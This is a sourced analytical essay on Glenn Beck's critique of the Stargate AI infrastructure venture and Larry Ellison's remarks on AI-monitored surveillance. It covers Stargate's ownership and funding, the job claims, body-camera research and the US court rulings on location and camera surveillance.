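# Glenn Beck's criticism of the Stargate project and Larry Ellison's AI surveillance remarks

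## What Ellison said, what was announced, and how Beck responded

Glenn Beck is an American conservative radio host and a co-founder of Blaze Media, the company behind the news site TheBlaze. Larry Ellison co-founded the software company Oracle and is its chairman and chief technology officer. In September 2024, Ellison told investors that constant recording, with artificial intelligence (AI) watching the cameras, would keep citizens "on their best behavior." On 21 January 2025, Oracle, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company MGX announced Stargate, a venture to build AI data centers in the United States. Its stated goal was to invest $500 billion over four years. Beck discussed Stargate on his radio program two days later, and in an essay online by early June 2025, he tied the venture to Ellison's remark.

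Beck treats the remark as a statement of what Ellison intends. Whether that reading is justified depends partly on what Ellison said and where he said it, and people have introduced several errors in repeating the quotation.

### The remark of September 2024

Ellison was speaking on 12 September 2024 at Oracle's Financial Analyst Meeting. Oracle (2024) offers a video replay of his 74-minute question-and-answer session, but no transcript. The fullest written version of his remarks is in *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here*, an article on the technology news site 404 Media.

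Ellison was describing products that Oracle could sell. He began with AI cameras to keep strangers out of schools, then moved on to a cheap police body camera that never really switches off and sends its video to headquarters, where AI watches it. He brought up a case in Memphis in which five officers had beaten a man to death, and said that this "can't happen" with his cameras because everyone at headquarters would see it. The police would be on their best behavior, he said. "Citizens will be on their best behavior," he added, "because we're constantly recording and reporting everything that's going on." He then returned to the police, saying that a beating like the one in Memphis would set off an alarm and the chief would hear of it at once. "Every police officer is going to be supervised at all times," he said, and AI would report any problem to the sheriff, the chief or whoever else had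 to take control.

People who took Ellison to be talking about the general public were right, although he mentioned citizens in only one sentence of a passage about police misconduct. That sentence was hardly a slip of the tongue, since he had just said the same thing about the police in nearly the same words, and he went on to describe drones that would follow fleeing cars.

The first report of the remark changed the order of Ellison's sentences. Business Insider's *Billionaire Larry Ellison says a vast AI-fueled surveillance system can ensure* (2024) put the supervised officers first and the citizens directly after them, inside a single pair of quotation marks. In this version, the passage widens from the police to everybody and omits the mention of Memphis. Fortune (2025) still printed this version a year later. Hetzner (2024), in *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance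 state*, quoted the sentence about citizens by itself and asked Oracle to clarify it, but Oracle did not respond.

Writers have also disagreed about whether Ellison was promoting AI surveillance or warning about it. Business Insider wrote that he spoke "gleefully," and 404 Media described a pitch to investors. By June 2026, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison* was presenting the same words as "a dire warning" about the erosion of privacy. That reading is hard to reconcile with the transcript, in which Ellison quotes a $70 price for the body cameras.

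### The White House announcement

Donald Trump announced Stargate four months later, on his first full day back in office, in the Roosevelt Room of the White House with Ellison, SoftBank's chairman and chief executive Masayoshi Son, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), the transcript of the event, records Trump introducing "a new American company" that would invest at least $500 billion in AI infrastructure and create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately." Son described the $500 billion as a goal for the next four years and said the partners would start deploying $100 billion at once. Altman spoke of hundreds of thousands of jobs. In presenting the project, none of them said how many of those jobs would last beyond construction, a point Beck later pressed.

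Nover, in *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley*, called Stargate a private investment. At the announcement, Trump offered to use emergency declarations to let the companies build power plants alongside their data centers. Boak and Miller (2025), in *Trump holds first news conference, announcing major AI investment*, reported that the plans dated to 2024, under Joe Biden, and that construction had already started, although all three executives credited Trump with making the project possible. Ellison said that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were going up in Texas, starting in Abilene, and that the number would grow to twenty.

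Ellison otherwise talked about medicine. He described electronic health records that would let a doctor on a reservation see how a specialist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer hospital, would treat the same patient. When Trump asked what AI would do about cancer, Ellison said that tumor fragments float in the blood, so AI could find a cancer early from a blood test. After the tumor's genes were sequenced, he said, it would be possible to design an mRNA vaccine against that patient's cancer and have robots make it "in about 48 hours." That was the time needed to produce a vaccine under a system still in development, and he gave no date by which patients could expect one. He did not mention cameras, policing or surveillance either time he spoke.

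According to Gerut (2025), in *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project*, Son was to be Stargate's chairman. He also made the most far-reaching claim of the day. He said artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, was "coming very, very soon." Artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far surpasses humans in every intellectual field, would follow and solve problems that mankind had never imagined it could solve. Beck's program, which discussed AGI and ASI two days later, was therefore responding to an ambition that the venture's own chairman had announced at the White House.

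### The January broadcast

By then people were sharing the September clip again. One documented route by which Stargate material reached Beck was through the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. On the 23 January edition of its podcast *In the Tank*, the host, Donald Kendal, said he had been excited by the announcement and had at first thought Stargate was a government program. He then learned that the government had no direct financing role and that MGX was among the investors. This alarmed him because he associated the United Arab Emirates with the World Economic Forum (WEF), the Swiss-based organization that runs the Davos meetings. He also told listeners about Ellison's remark and had the clip played.

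Kendal said he had been texting his findings the night before to Justin Haskins, a senior fellow at Heartland and Beck's co-author on *The Great Reset* and *Dark Future*. Haskins added his own material and sent everything to Beck, who invited him on the show. Kendal said Haskins was on the air for about half an hour that morning.

Searches turned up no recording or transcript of the January broadcast, so this account of what the two men said relies on The Glenn Beck Program's published summary, titled "WARNING: Anti-Humanists Swarm to Trump's Stargate Project." According to the summary, the show opened with good news about Trump's popularity and his first moves on immigration, then covered the drug cartels before turning to Stargate. Beck argued that Stargate would be either the greatest technological invention since electricity or the downfall of society, and he discussed both the benefits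 of AI and its "terrifying downsides." Haskins then joined him to talk about a "man versus machine" battle over AI, AGI and ASI, and about a coming change that could mean the end of humanity and freedom. The other guest, former investment banker Carol Roth, discussed small business and the economy.

The summary mentions neither Ellison nor surveillance. Beck may well have known about the clip that morning, given what Kendal had been collecting, and he may have played it, but the summary is a paragraph of promotional text and is poor evidence either way. The essay is the reliable source for Beck's view of Ellison, though its phrases can't be assumed to have appeared in the broadcast.

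### The Stargate essay

The full title is "Stargate's dark truth—Can AI force you to behave?" According to a note at the end of the copy on Beck's website, TheBlaze published it first. That copy is undated, but it appears beside an item about Greta Thunberg's voyage toward Gaza, which began at the start of June 2025. The text also refers to MGX, a company founded in 2024, as dating from "last year."

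In *Stargate's dark truth*, Beck says he has warned about centralized power and runaway technology for thirty years. He had long expected a showdown by 2030, and he identifies Stargate as its trigger. He argues that the promised jobs are temporary infrastructure jobs, while the companies that control the AI will gain lasting power. Part of their money comes from MGX, and so from a government he considers deeply aligned with the WEF. He cites Ellison's remark as evidence of what such people want, and calls it "digital totalitarianism." He also expects people, especially the poor, to welcome AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks for them, such as planning a trip or managing a household, and to accept dependence and surveillance in exchange for the convenience. Beck agrees with Trump that America should reach AGI before China, and he hopes AI will help cure cancer by 2030. But he calls AI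 "the perfect jailer" and doubts that people could escape the cage after building it. He thinks nobody can stop Stargate, and he proposes a parallel movement for human dignity, decentralization and liberty.

Beck's argument is about who owns the technology, how surveillance affects people's conduct, and whether a society that depends on AI could ever give it up. Ellison's sentence matters to all three questions. It is Beck's only direct evidence of what the people behind Stargate intend, because he quotes nobody else who runs or funds it.

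### Two errors about the remark

Beck misquotes Ellison. He introduces the sentence with "His words?" and then prints "Citizens will have to be on their best behavior," but Ellison said "will be." The 404 Media transcript, the quotations in Business Insider and Hetzner, and the recording played on the Heartland Institute's podcast all have "will be." *Tech titan Larry Ellison teases AI-powered surveillance state*, published by Beck's own company, Blaze Media, the week after the analyst meeting, also quoted the sentence accurately and mentioned that Ellison had framed the cameras as a way to curb police brutality.

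The extra words may have come from Kendal, but this is a guess. Shortly before the clip ran on *In the Tank*, he told listeners that everyone "is going to have to be on their best behavior," which he called a direct quote. The quote contained the same mistake, and Kendal gave it on the day Haskins went on Beck's show with the material the two had gathered.

The small change from "will be" to "will have to be" turns Ellison's forecast of how people act when they know a camera is on them into a requirement, as if he were laying down rules. The essay goes further in the line under its title, where Ellison "says" that advanced AI will force citizens to behave. Beck also writes that Ellison promised the most advanced surveillance system in human history, but 404 Media's transcript contains no such promise.

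Even so, it is fair to infer compulsion from the accurate quotation. Ellison expected good behavior because Oracle's system would be recording and reporting, and reporting implies that something happens to the person reported. Hetzner's article quotes him correctly, and a photo caption on it describes people as having "no choice" but to behave. Beck could have made his case from Ellison's actual words, but he cut the half of the sentence that would have supported it best.

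Other writers have placed the remark at the wrong event. In June 2026 Common Dreams, a progressive news site, ran an essay in which Tom Valovic wrote that Ellison made it "in the press conference announcing" Stargate, and quoted the two sentences in Business Insider's order. That cannot be right, because Business Insider had published those sentences four months before the press conference. The error matters because such a remark, made beside the president at Stargate's launch, would have amounted to a statement of the venture's purpose. Ellison was actually speaking to financial analysts about body cameras and drones that Oracle hoped to sell.

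Beck does not say that Ellison was talking about Stargate, but a reader who knows only his essay would naturally suppose so. He calls Ellison "a chief architect of Stargate" and says that he has "already made his intentions clear," without giving the date or occasion of the remark. Beck infers the connection between the cameras and the data centers, as Kendal had in January, from Oracle's and Ellison's involvement in both.

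## Who owns and pays for the technology

In his Stargate essay, Beck says the question is no longer whether to build AI but "Who is building it — and why?" He cares about this more than the promised jobs or cures, because a tool that saves lives can also "shackle minds," and its owners will decide how to use it. He judges those owners by Ellison's remark about AI surveillance and the money from MGX, which he traces to the United Arab Emirates.

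Much of Beck's criticism is reasonable, but he treats paying for Stargate, owning its equipment and controlling the AI as the same thing, when different companies do each of them.

### The funders

Beck names OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle, SoftBank and MGX as backers, and he is right about all but Microsoft. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* lists Microsoft only as a technology partner, alongside the chip companies Arm and Nvidia, and not as one of the equity funders, who put up money in return for a share of the venture. Microsoft did have an indirect interest, because it had already invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. But the deal weakened its position with OpenAI. Fortune reported that week that Microsoft was no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and kept only a right of first refusal.

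SoftBank took financial responsibility for the venture, OpenAI took operational responsibility, and MGX had neither role. OpenAI was also the only customer for the computing power. S&P Global (2025) described the planned $500 billion in infrastructure as "specifically for OpenAI."

Beck says the UAE government founded MGX, which is close to the truth. Abu Dhabi, the largest of the UAE's seven emirates, owns Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund that set up MGX in 2024 with the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The business technology site Verdict describes MGX as the emirate's fund for investing in AI. MGX also bought shares in OpenAI in 2024.

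An unelected foreign government was buying into the project through a fund, MGX, although the president had presented the project as a new American company. The man in charge of MGX was also in charge of that government's security policy. These facts are a good reason to ask what MGX gets for its money, and Beck could have ended his argument with them. He moves on to the WEF instead, where his evidence is much weaker.

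### The World Economic Forum

Beck writes that the WEF promoted a "Narrative Initiative" that asks humanity to adopt a new story in which the digital world matters as much as the physical one. He probably means the Great Narrative, which the WEF launched with the UAE government at a meeting in Dubai in November 2021. The organizers invited scholars and other thinkers to discuss the long-term future and develop a hopeful, shared account of it. Klaus Schwab, the WEF's founder, and Thierry Malleret then published a book of the same name that covered economics, the environment, geopolitics, society and technology. The UAE connection is therefore real, though Beck doesn't mention the joint launch, which is the best evidence for it. He also quotes nothing from the meeting or the book to show that either treated the digital world as equal to the physical one.

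He also says the WEF speaks openly of "a second wave of human evolution," built around technocratic rule and governed by AI itself. He names no speaker, document or date for the quotation, so readers can't tell whether it came from a WEF report, a guest on a Davos panel or somebody writing about the WEF.

Even a well-sourced quotation would not settle whether the WEF controls MGX. About a thousand large companies, including competitors in nearly every industry, pay to belong to the WEF, so a tie to it is weak evidence of what any one of them will do. Control would probably involve a board seat, a shareholding or a condition attached to the money, and Beck points to none of these. The Dubai meeting fits the opposite reading at least as well, that a rich government hosted a prestigious organization and gained some prestige from it.

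### Three Mile Island and nuclear power

Beck also accuses elites of hypocrisy. He writes that the elites who warned about global warming now demand nuclear power for their AI, and that Microsoft is buying Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant that was once a symbol of nuclear catastrophe.

In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for twenty years from Constellation Energy, the owner of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Constellation agreed to restart a reactor there that had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. The 1979 accident happened in the other reactor, which will stay shut. The contract gives Microsoft a strong claim on the plant's output but no ownership. It is unrelated to Stargate, which Microsoft did not fund.

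Stargate has turned mostly to natural gas for power. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and public filings, covered seven US sites in April 2026. At least three were to have their own gas plants, and none was to have a nuclear plant. Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way* (2026) reported that the state permitted 620 gas engines for the Shackelford County site in November. The earlier permit had covered 210 engines, which could supply less than half of the power the campus needed.

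In *America's Power Grid Crisis Exposed*, a Glenn Beck Program broadcast, Beck himself called for new nuclear plants to power AI. The rush transcript is undated, but Beck's co-host mentions that the book *Abundance* has just come out, which places the broadcast in spring 2025, probably within weeks of the essay. Beck was reacting to congressional testimony by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. He concluded from it that data centers would go from 3 percent of America's energy use to 99 percent, and that the country needed hundreds of nuclear plants to keep up with China.

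The 99 percent figure can't be right. In the same passage, Beck puts the expected growth at 29 gigawatts by 2027 and another 67 by 2030. American power plants have a combined capacity of well over 1,000 gigawatts, so 96 more would be a large addition but less than a tenth of existing capacity.

Beck can support nuclear power without hypocrisy, since his complaint is about people who opposed it and then changed their minds. But his responses to that change are hard to reconcile. On the air, he supposed that Schmidt had been "green, green, green for a long time" and was glad that he now wanted every source of energy. In the essay, he says the same change by unnamed elites shows that AI "isn't about helping you. It's about controlling you." A company that needs a great deal of electricity will want nuclear power whether it plans to use AI for medicine or surveillance.

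### The jobs

On the radio, Beck was delighted by the work a nuclear building program would bring: "So many jobs. Good-paying jobs." In the essay, he dismisses Stargate's 100,000 jobs as "infrastructure jobs, not long-term employment." Building a reactor is also infrastructure work, though it usually takes longer than building a data center.

He is right that construction at any one site does not last long. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) reports that land clearing for the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, began in May 2024. The first building was running by late September 2025, about sixteen months later, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two of the eight were running by 1 November 2026. Most of the builders' work in Abilene therefore took about two and a half years. Some builders may have moved next door, where Microsoft has taken over a planned expansion that OpenAI gave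 up.

A count of Abilene's permanent staff would help show whether most of the jobs are temporary, but Epoch AI's record of the site has no employment figures. The partners did not say at the White House how many jobs would be temporary and how many permanent.

*Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) reports that about 700 union tradespeople were to build the $16 billion campus in Saline Township, Michigan. At that rate, $500 billion would employ roughly 22,000. This estimate is crude, because it leaves out chip factories, suppliers and power plants, and crews turn over during a project. Still, it suggests that 100,000 jobs would be hard to reach through construction work only, let alone "almost immediately," as Trump had said. Beck doubted that the jobs would last, but he was, if anything, too generous in accepting that the project might bring 100,000 of them.

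### Stargate in late 2026

Beck was also too trusting about the money. He wrote that "Big Tech is putting its money where its mouth is" by pledging $100 billion upfront. Fortune had observed two days after Stargate was announced that nobody had explained where the billions would come from, and that the project looked like a collection of earlier deals and loose plans.

In February 2026 the AI news site The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that the Stargate joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers because the partners could not agree on who was responsible for what. OpenAI had tried to build its own data centers but failed to get financing, and then returned to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI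 had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture and now preferred to lease. OpenAI called Stargate an "umbrella" for its computing strategy.

Construction went ahead anyway. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, said the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) made clear that "securing" meant signing contracts. At the time, Epoch AI estimated that about 0.3 gigawatts was running, all of it in Abilene. The seven sites had more than 9 gigawatts planned in total, about as much as New York City uses at its peak.

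By November, Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had 824 megawatts for its computers, not counting cooling and lighting, and computing power equal to about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The estimated cost was $31.2 billion, about 6 percent of the $500 billion goal, with nearly half of the four years gone. Total spending is higher because crews are also working at other sites, though they had finished little there. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) found nothing running in July at SoftBank's site in Milam County, Texas, and projects that the site will cost $32.5 billion.

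In July, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reported plans for a 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia, where OpenAI was offering commitments to residents to prevent opposition. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank subsidiary, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

At Stargate's Abilene site, the infrastructure company Crusoe constructed the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. SoftBank was to own the hardware in Milam County and at a smaller site in Ohio, and Oracle was to own it at the other five sites. MGX, the investor that worried Beck most, does not own the hardware at any of the seven sites. OpenAI controls the AI but owns very little of the equipment that runs it, so a list of Stargate's funders does not reliably show who will decide what the AI does.

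Owning the equipment brings financial risk as well as power. Oracle is the main tenant of a large data center under construction in New Mexico, and in September 2026 it sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a claim that events beyond its control had interfered with a contract. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that Oracle had to secure the site's electricity and cover the debt costs, and could not end the lease under any circumstances. The notice would let Oracle pay a lower rent for longer if the power came late. Oracle said the project was still on schedule, but its shares fell about 4 percent. Beck expected Stargate's owners to be the "real winners," and Oracle may yet be one, but it has also taken on a large share of the risk.

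### Ellison's other holdings

Beck's worry about concentrated ownership looks stronger when applied to Ellison than to Stargate. Oreskovic (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's Stargate puts on a Texas-size show* that Ellison owned more than 40 percent of Oracle's shares. That summer, a company run by his son David bought Paramount, which owns CBS, for $8 billion. David Ellison reportedly also wanted Warner, the owner of CNN.

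Oracle was then also in line for a share of TikTok's US business, which American law required its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to give up. When the deal closed in January 2026, Oracle, MGX and the private equity firm Silver Lake each took 15 percent of the new company, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. Oracle stores the American users' data and oversees the security of the algorithm that picks their videos.

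Two of Stargate's four original funders therefore hold 30 percent of one of the country's most popular sources of news and entertainment. Beck's essay came out months before the deal, so he could not have cited it, but the deal supports his suspicion better than anything he did cite because it involves the same two investors and concerns what Americans see every day. It doesn't show that either investor has used TikTok to push a political line, or that the two act together.

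### Public ownership and the Sanders plan

If a few rich owners are the danger, one remedy is to give the public a share. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed this at the start of June 2026. Fortune (2026) explained that his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which the companies would pay in shares to a public fund. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders says that the public's representatives would make up half of each company's board and could block decisions that harmed Americans. The plan could also send every American a check for $1,000.

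Beck attacked Sanders's plan within days. "Do not allow our government to get deeper in bed with these AI companies," he said, according to Blaze Media's *Bernie Sanders drops radical new AI plan* (2026). He agreed with Sanders that the developers had built their systems "on your back," using everyone's data. But he thought AI was already learning to manipulate people, and that giving politicians half the votes would hand the government "unimaginable power." He said the government had secretly arranged to collect royalties from Pfizer on Covid vaccines, which in his view showed what happens when the state profits from a company it is supposed to watch. He also expected the products to get worse, and compared them to the Soviet Union's ZiL, which he called "the worst car ever made."

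Beck objects to joining state power to AI in both cases. He distrusted MGX because a government stood behind it, and Sanders would put a government behind three American AI companies. The same objection should apply to the Trump administration. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had pitched the idea of public AI shares to Trump in early 2025 and had discussed it again with senior officials in the weeks before the report. In that version, the companies would hand over shares voluntarily, and the returns might go to households as dividends. Blaze Media's article on Beck's attack mentions only the Sanders plan.

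A fund that held shares without voting rights would meet part of Beck's objection. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and Fortune (2026) puts this year's at $1,200. A national AI fund could pay people similarly without having a say over company boards. But the government would still gain whenever the companies did, which was Beck's complaint about Pfizer. Berkman Klein Center's *Bernie Sanders' AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026) calls for public institutions to develop and run their own AI models, an alternative Beck would presumably like even less.

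That leaves private ownership, spread widely enough that no company or family dominates. Beck's essay calls this "decentralization" but doesn't say what it would mean in practice. Letting the public buy shares is not enough, because anyone can buy Oracle stock and Ellison still owns more than 40 percent of it. Breaking up the largest companies would fit Beck's principles, but it would take a strong government. AI that people could run on their own computers would fit them better. But Beck also wants America to reach AGI before China, and the companies trying to build it are using campuses like the one in Abilene, where each of the eight buildings costs almost $4 billion.

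## Whether constant recording makes people obey

Beck cares who owns the technology because he thinks the owners could use it to control how everyone else behaves. His evidence is Ellison's prediction that people under constant recording would be on their best behavior. Ellison may have been wrong. Even if he was right, American courts might not allow the system he had in mind, and that system might be unrelated to Stargate.

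### The system Ellison described

In the remarks 404 Media transcribed, an officer wears a vest with two camera lenses attached to a smartphone. The cameras send video to headquarters all day, and police cars carry cameras too. 404 Media took this to mean the video would go to Oracle's data centers. AI watches it there and alerts the officer's superiors when something goes wrong. A self-flying drone that spots a forest fire drops down to look for a person nearby who might have started it. Common Dreams also mentions front-door cameras, but they do not appear in 404 Media's transcript.

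An officer could ask for two minutes of privacy in the bathroom or an hour at lunch, but the camera would keep recording, and a judge could order the police to open the video. Philip Lukens, a former police chief in Nebraska, objected to this in Police1's *AI in policing*. He wrote that many departments let members of the public ask an officer to turn the camera off, and that people would lose trust in the police if it stayed on.

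Ellison first argued for the system as a way to supervise the police, and that argument is strong. People review 5 percent or less of the video that body cameras already produce, according to *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera* (Watts, del Pozo and colleagues, 2025). Phoenix's police alone uploaded more than 483,000 hours in 2020. Body cameras and a police camera on a pole recorded the beating of Tyre Nichols in Memphis in January 2023, which Ellison mentioned, but nobody stopped it. Software can also find problems in old footage. Researchers who applied AI to thousands of recordings found underreported stops, racial disparities in how officers treated people, and unclear requests for consent to a search, according to the University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities*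 (2026).

Three weeks after the Stargate announcement, Ellison urged governments to "unify all of the national data" in one database that an AI model could read, so that officials could ask it any question they liked. He was speaking by video link with Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’*, reported that he wanted to include health records and citizens' genomes so that AI could diagnose diseases earlier, and that he expected it to catch fraud in government spending. According to the organizer's press release, World Governments Summit's *Oracle CTO* (2025), he also asked for data on farms, utilities and borders, and praised the UAE for how much data it holds. He said each country should keep its data centers on its own soil to protect privacy. Quiroz-Gutierrez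 pointed out that a single database would also attract hackers, and that hackers had broken into the US Treasury two months before.

Beck's essay leaves out the Dubai speech, which would have supported his argument. In it, Ellison spoke to governments about the records of entire populations. In these accounts, he did not propose adding police video to the national database, but a government that had both could match a face on a street camera to a medical file.

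### Beck's record on surveillance

Beck infers from Ellison's remark that a state able to record everyone can force everyone to conform, and he calls this "digital totalitarianism." He does not explain how this would happen. Presumably people would learn that the AI reports them to someone who can punish them, and would start avoiding anything that person might dislike, legal or not. Giving up lawful speech or conduct for fear of being watched is called a chilling effect. This differs from deterring crime, though Ellison's phrase "best behavior" could cover both.

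Beck made this argument long before Ellison's remark. In January 2012, according to Blaze Media's *Say Hello to 1984* (2012), he spent much of a show on Barack Obama's plan for online identity credentials, the Department of Homeland Security's monitoring of journalists and social media, and facial recognition from passport photos. In June 2013, when news broke that the government was collecting phone and internet data, he told listeners that they were being monitored and should demand to know what officials were doing. He refused to discuss whether George W. Bush had begun it, saying "I don't care if it started with Jesus" (Hallowell, *Welcome to 1984*).

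Beck returned to the subject during Biden's presidency. In the broadcast *EXPOSED*, he read out a report by the conservative magazine The Federalist on more than 500 federal contracts and grants related to misinformation. Some were for AI that could find "problematic" speech online. He also warned listeners never to let an airport scan their eyes.

Beck has therefore criticized surveillance under presidents of both parties. He shares Trump's goal of beating China, but he published the Stargate essay while Trump was promoting the project. His earlier targets were mostly government agencies, while Ellison is a businessman who sells to them.

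### The effect on police officers

The largest experiment on body cameras took place in Washington, D.C. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, reports that the city's police department randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. The researchers compared the two groups' records over at least seven months. Per 1,000 officers, those with cameras had an estimated 74 more uses of force and 57 more complaints a year. Neither difference was statistically significant. For the use of force, the margin of error runs from about 97 fewer incidents to 245 more.

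Most officers with cameras used them as instructed, uploading about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for officers without them. Yokum and his co-authors considered whether the public's phones had already made officers so careful that body cameras could not improve their behavior. But they found no effect at night either, when fewer other cameras are around. Officers without cameras often worked beside colleagues who had them, which might have improved both groups' behavior equally, but neither group's record changed when the cameras arrived.

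Ellison could reply that the officers had little reason to worry about video that nobody would watch. Watts and colleagues make the same point about body cameras in general, and AI review makes it possible to test that claim. Most of the trials so far have used Truleo, which transcribes the audio from an officer's camera after the shift and labels what was said. It rates an encounter "highly professional" if the officer speaks at least 25 words before taking official action, is not impolite, and neither uses nor threatens force. It rates an encounter "substandard" only if a supervisor confirms that the officer's language broke the department's rules.

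In Aurora, Colorado, inappropriate language, including profanity, insults and threats, fell by 57 percent among 220 officers during six months of AI review of body camera footage, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. The city still let its $250,000 contract with Truleo expire. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports randomized trials in two large agencies and calls the results "mixed but positive." Substandard encounters became rarer in the agency under a consent decree (a legally binding agreement to reform). Highly professional encounters became more common in the other agency, which had no outside oversight. Aurora was also under a consent decree and may well be the agency in the first trial, so its 57 percent drop should not count as separate evidence.

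The results were weaker in two small Arizona departments. According to *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, officers under AI review earned more of the top ratings, but the difference was not significant. Use of force fell significantly in one department, Apache Junction, where only 35 officers took part. When the researchers combined the two departments, some results showed a drop in force, but the evidence for this weakened after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

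AI review probably makes some officers more polite. Its other effects are harder to judge because the same software sets the standard and does much of the measuring, and an officer can improve a rating by talking longer. In *Silicon Valley is building a god in its own image*, a Blaze column on Ellison's remark, Anderson (2026) argued that surveillance produces "practiced actors" instead of good citizens. He may be right about the officers' motives, but a driver at a traffic stop would still prefer an officer who acts polite to one who doesn't.

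### The effect on everyone else

Ellison also expected recording to make citizens behave, but body cameras seem unlikely to do so. Patterson's *Is There a Civilizing Effect on Citizens?* used observations of 166 encounters between police and citizens in Tempe, Arizona. A camera can calm someone down only if it is on and the person is behaving badly, notices the camera, and is clear-headed enough to respond to it. Two of the encounters (1.2 percent) met all four conditions.

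Fixed cameras do better. SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018) summarizes a review of 76 studies of video surveillance in public places, which found that it reduced crime by 13 percent on average. The largest and most consistent reductions were in car parks, and cameras that staff actively monitored reduced crime more than ones that only recorded. The finding about monitoring gives Ellison's view some support, since AI would in a sense monitor every camera. But a 13 percent drop in crime is much less than he predicted when he said citizens would be on their best behavior.

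Crime figures do not measure whether cameras also discourage lawful conduct, as Beck fears. Lukens also worried about this, writing of a fine line between promoting good behavior and making people change their actions out of fear. The better-known evidence comes from the internet. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, all of them legal to read. Traffic dropped after June 2013, when Edward Snowden exposed the same surveillance programs that Beck was denouncing on the air.

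Other news may have contributed to the drop, and people may be more nervous about what they read than about how they act in the street. But the programs were already years old in June 2013, and the change that month was that the public found out about them. If cameras work the same way, people's beliefs about who is watching may matter more than what the AI can detect. Ellison's talk of "constantly recording and reporting" could itself have some chilling effect, and so could Beck's warnings about it.

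Police have also used some of this technology for trivial matters. 404 Media notes that they have sent drones to watch house parties, noisy teenagers and a person bouncing a ball against a garage.

### What the courts allow

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant for a search. For a long time, courts held that watching someone in public was not a search. The Supreme Court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that under *Carpenter*, police conduct a search when they get days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company. Records that long can reveal where a person sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, which an officer would not learn from seeing that person briefly in public.

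On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court applied the same principle to a few hours of location data that police had obtained from Google. *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (Bomboy, 2026) notes that such a request will generally require a warrant. The police had a "geofence" warrant covering the phones in a certain area at a certain time, but the justices left it to lower courts to decide whether that warrant was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court geofence ruling expands constitutional privacy protection for electronic records*.

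Phones report their own location, and cameras can also track people. In 2020, Baltimore's police used planes to photograph most of the city by day. The images showed people only as dots. Police1 cites a ruling that the program was lawful, but the full federal appeals court reversed it in 2021. The judges reasoned that police could follow the dots over time and work out who the people were.

Courts are now divided over whether police need a warrant to search data from license plate cameras, most prominently those of the company Flock. In Oklahoma, a sheriff's deputy searched Flock's database for a car, apparently just because it had a California plate, and got a month of its movements, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Judge Sara Hill called this "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and threw out the evidence. Flock expects a higher court to overturn her ruling (Constantin, 2026,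 *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*). In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected Hill's reasoning and held that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements (Tom Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, Newsweek). An Ohio court also ruled that police need no warrant for this data (Frank, 2026, *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants For Flock Camera*).

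Legal commentators disagree about whether challenges to license plate cameras will succeed. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, reads the recent cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional, but Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (2026) says the challengers are unlikely to win.

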